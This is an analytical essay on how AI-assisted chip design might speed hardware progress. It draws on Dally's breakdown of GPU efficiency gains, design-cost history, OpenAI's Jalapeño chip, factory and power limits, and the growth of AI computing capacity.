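AI-driven design could speed up hardware progress more by improving chips than by delivering them sooner. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) shows that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU running trained networks rose about a thousandfold in ten years. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a transcript of a later talk by Dally, extends the comparison to 12 years and a 5,000-fold gain.

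| Source of gain | Ten years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | About 13 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

The factor of 13 is the amount needed to reach Dally's total. Both totals amount to doubling about once a year, while improvements in the manufacturing process alone made chips only about 10% better a year.

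The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so shortening numbers from 32 bits to 16 cuts it to about a quarter. Complex instructions also save energy because they do more arithmetic for each instruction fetched. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does 128 operations, which use 110 picojoules on top of the same 30, raising the share to 79%.

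These were mainly architects' ideas, and a faster placement or routing program wouldn't have produced them. They also took time to mature. Dally co-wrote a 2015 paper showing that most connections in a neural network could be removed without loss of accuracy, then spent four or five years looking for a practical way for hardware to use this. AI that quickly came up with and tested such ideas could be worth much more than AI that only shortened the layout stage.

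AI reportedly helped shrink Jalapeño's matrix engines by 10%. If a whole chip shrank by that much and designers filled the space with more arithmetic units, it would do about 11% more work. At a rate of one doubling per year, that is less than two months of progress.

The old sources of gain can't all recur on the same scale. Overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs is down to about 11%, so removing all of it would add a factor of only about 1.1. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to four, which is three halvings for a 32-fold gain. Two more halvings, down to one bit, would add a factor of about 10 if they worked as well as the earlier ones. With another doubling from sparsity and another threefold gain from the process, the total would be

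10 × 1.1 × 2 × 3 = 66

That is far less than 5,000, but it doesn't count new ideas. Davidson and colleagues similarly estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, though they measure it differently. At a doubling every year, progress would use up a hundredfold gain in less than seven years. Going further would require a different kind of technology, and Davidson and colleagues' million-fold figure assumes that chips get close to the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit.

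Dally says in the 2026 talk that some of the easy gains are gone but that there is "still room for a bunch of doublings". He expects number formats shorter than four bits and mentions storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Nvidia's engineers used to rely on smaller transistors, but each new processor now needs new inventions. AI could help produce these inventions, but there is no historical growth rate for AI-made inventions of this kind.

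### What earlier automation did to costs and schedules

Previous design tools also made engineers much more productive. *Design* (2001), part of an industry forecast called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), uses a cost model to estimate their effect. It estimates that a low-power chip for a hand-held organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001, but would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design technology since 1993. That is about 23 times as much, equivalent to a productivity gain of 48% a year for eight years.

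Rather than pay $342 million to design an organiser chip, a company would have made a simpler one, so the model measures how much more complex a chip engineers could design for the same money. The actual cost hardly fell. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) puts the cost of hardware design at $15.7 million, and ITRS (2003) calls design cost the greatest threat to continuing the roadmap. The 2001 edition describes a "productivity gap", in which the number of transistors available grew faster than engineers' ability to use them.

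Schedules didn't get much shorter either. Intel's 486 took about three years in the late 1980s. A new accelerator takes 28 to 34 months if design takes 18 to 24 months and first shipments come ten months after tape-out. According to the published summary of Dally's 2026 talk, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, or 1,500 people for two years. Two schedules can't establish a trend, but they fit the ITRS account that companies used most of the extra productivity to build larger, more complicated chips.

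They may do so again with AI, but they have less room than before to use the extra productivity on larger dies. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU is already as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and so is Jalapeño's compute die. A company can still join more dies or make each one more complex, but it might therefore use more of the gain to finish sooner or to make more kinds of chip.

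### Cheaper design and more varied chips

Ricursive's founders, Goldie and Mirhoseini, want to let companies order custom chips without employing design teams, which they call going from "fabless" to "designless". In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, they argue that any AI workload that runs at sufficient scale could have its own chip. They also mention uses that need low power or a fast response, such as hearing aids and augmented reality.

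A custom chip pays off only if it sells or saves enough to cover its fixed costs. Suppose the design costs $300 million, the masks cost $30 million, and each chip saves its owner $3,000 compared with buying a general-purpose one. The owner needs 110,000 chips to break even. If AI cuts the design cost to $30 million, 20,000 chips are enough. Free design would lower the number only to 10,000, because the owner still has to pay for the masks.

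The cost of masks has become a larger obstacle. In 2003, ITRS estimated that a set of masks and a probe card, which connects a chip to test equipment, together cost about $1 million. Verkor's researchers cite an estimate of over $30 million for the masks alone in a 2-nanometre process. Small companies may therefore benefit most from faster design on older processes, where masks are cheaper.

Dally doubts that the computing core is the hard part of a custom chip. He says a person could write the Verilog for one bioinformatics chip's core in an afternoon, but the memory system, on-chip network and programmable parts took most of the work. In the long term, he proposes a GPU with a configurable section that uses the chip's existing memory and network. This would give some of the benefit of a custom chip without a new tape-out, and Nvidia would naturally prefer it to a market full of rival designs.

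Jalapeño is custom-made, but Shan and colleagues describe it as a general chip for running AI models, including other companies'. It is therefore better evidence that a newcomer can design a competitive accelerator than that every workload needs its own chip.

### Verification, factories, power and software

Verification is still the longest stage of Nvidia's design process, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. AI could help a lot here, but writing tests faster is useful only if the tests are correct.

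Manufacturing takes up more of the schedule than it once did. In 2001, ITRS reported that manufacturing took weeks, while design and verification took months or years. Leading processes now take months in the factory, and design software can't shorten most of that time. Rubin's ten months from tape-out to first shipments aren't directly comparable with the ITRS manufacturing figure, because they also include packaging, testing and software work.

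An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, which joins its dies to stacks of fast memory. One Blackwell GPU has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so a shortage of stacks can hold up finished dies. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a new generation of this memory that only a few accelerators had adopted by August 2026. Better architecture can reduce the demand on memory by reusing data locally, which lowers the bandwidth a chip needs and saves a lot of energy. According to Dally's slides, reading a word takes 640 picojoules from off-chip memory and 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic units.

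Equipment also limits the number of chips, and this limit takes longer to lift. A chipmaker that needs more capacity has to build a factory, and ASML has to build the lithography machines for it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this takes years. Production also takes time to increase in existing factories. OpenAI had working samples of Jalapeño by June 2026, more than a year before most of the planned output, though it may have chosen to wait for the revised version.

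Faster design could help most where power is the limit. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space, and that operators can add GPUs much faster than grid connections. Some operators install gas turbines on site to avoid the wait. A gigawatt could run at most 1.4 million Jalapeño chips at 700 watts each, before counting the power used for networking and cooling. Once a site reaches its power limit, it can increase its computing capacity only by doing more work per watt.

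A new generation of chips can be much more energy-efficient than the last. Shan and colleagues estimate that Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Nvidia's GB200 systems, based on figures from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. An operator without a new grid connection could therefore gain far more by replacing its chips than by waiting to add more of the old ones.

Software has protected established chipmakers, because a new chip needs efficient programs before customers can use it. AI seems to be lowering this barrier quickly. OpenAI's team started without software for the Jalapeño chip and had strong results after three months of working with the physical chip. Its coding model, Codex, wrote many of the kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic. In some settings, throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. Huxiu reports that, for two important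 kinds of kernel, the optimised versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as experts' handwritten ones.

The same skill also improves installed chips. Dally's slides show that software updates made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard training benchmark. AI that writes better kernels can deliver gains like that in weeks, while a better chip arrives at least ten months after tape-out.

### Growth in AI computing capacity

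Any speed-up from AI design would add to very fast growth. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate in 2023 was about sixfold. In November, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* estimated the growth in how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. Epoch attributes much of that growth to newer chips and expects it to slow.

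If sales of computing power double every nine months, a chip that did twice as much work from the same factory output would put sales nine months ahead of the trend. An 11% gain would put them about six weeks ahead. Both are one-time gains unless the next generation also improves faster than before.

A lasting increase in the rate of chip improvement would have a much larger effect. Suppose chips get 1.4 times as good each year and companies buy 1.8 times as many, so capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.4 × 1.8). If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, each year would bring two years of gains, making chips 1.96 times as good (1.4 × 1.4). Capacity would then grow about 3.5-fold a year and double in under seven months instead of nine. This acceleration is substantial, but far smaller than the tenfold speed-up in design that might have caused it.

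Using more chips has mattered almost as much as improving them. Dally says the computing power needed to train a leading model rose about 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Better GPUs contributed a factor of 5,000, and running many of them in parallel contributed a factor of 2,000. Faster design can't replace using more chips, which depends on factories, electricity and money.

### What optimists and sceptics expect

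Mirhoseini argues that developers can't design models and chips together today because a new chip takes so much longer to develop than a new model. If AI closed that gap, they could adapt each to the other and get more from every unit of computing. OpenAI describes a similar cycle in which efficient chips allow better models, which bring in revenue to pay for the next chips.

Jalapeño is the optimists' best example because it beat Rubin on work per watt in OpenAI's tests, although TSMC makes both chips on the same generation of process. Good design can evidently still make a large difference without a better manufacturing process. Shan and colleagues also see Jalapeño's schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, practical decisions and a strong team. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one custom chip to the next, which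 saves time whether or not AI is used.

Dally is more cautious, despite Nvidia's heavy use of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports his view that AI is still not close to designing a processor by itself. He also expects smaller gains from each new manufacturing process. Sceptics can accept every reported gain in design speed and still expect capacity to grow modestly, because engineers may use the time saved to design more complex chips, or finished designs may have to wait for factories and power.

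The two sides disagree most about r for chip design alone, which is the number of times a chip's useful work per watt doubles when total design effort doubles and the manufacturing process stays the same. The optimists' view holds only if r stays well above 1 as the easy ideas run out. Measuring r would require companies to publish the engineering hours and AI computing used to design successive chips on one process, along with the chips' performance.

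Jalapeño's revised version does about 25% more work per watt, but the value of r this implies depends heavily on how much design effort the revision added, and that figure is missing. If the revision added 10% to the total design effort, r would be log 1.25 / log 1.10, or about 2.3. If it added 50%, r would be about 0.55, too low for the chip-design loop to accelerate by itself.
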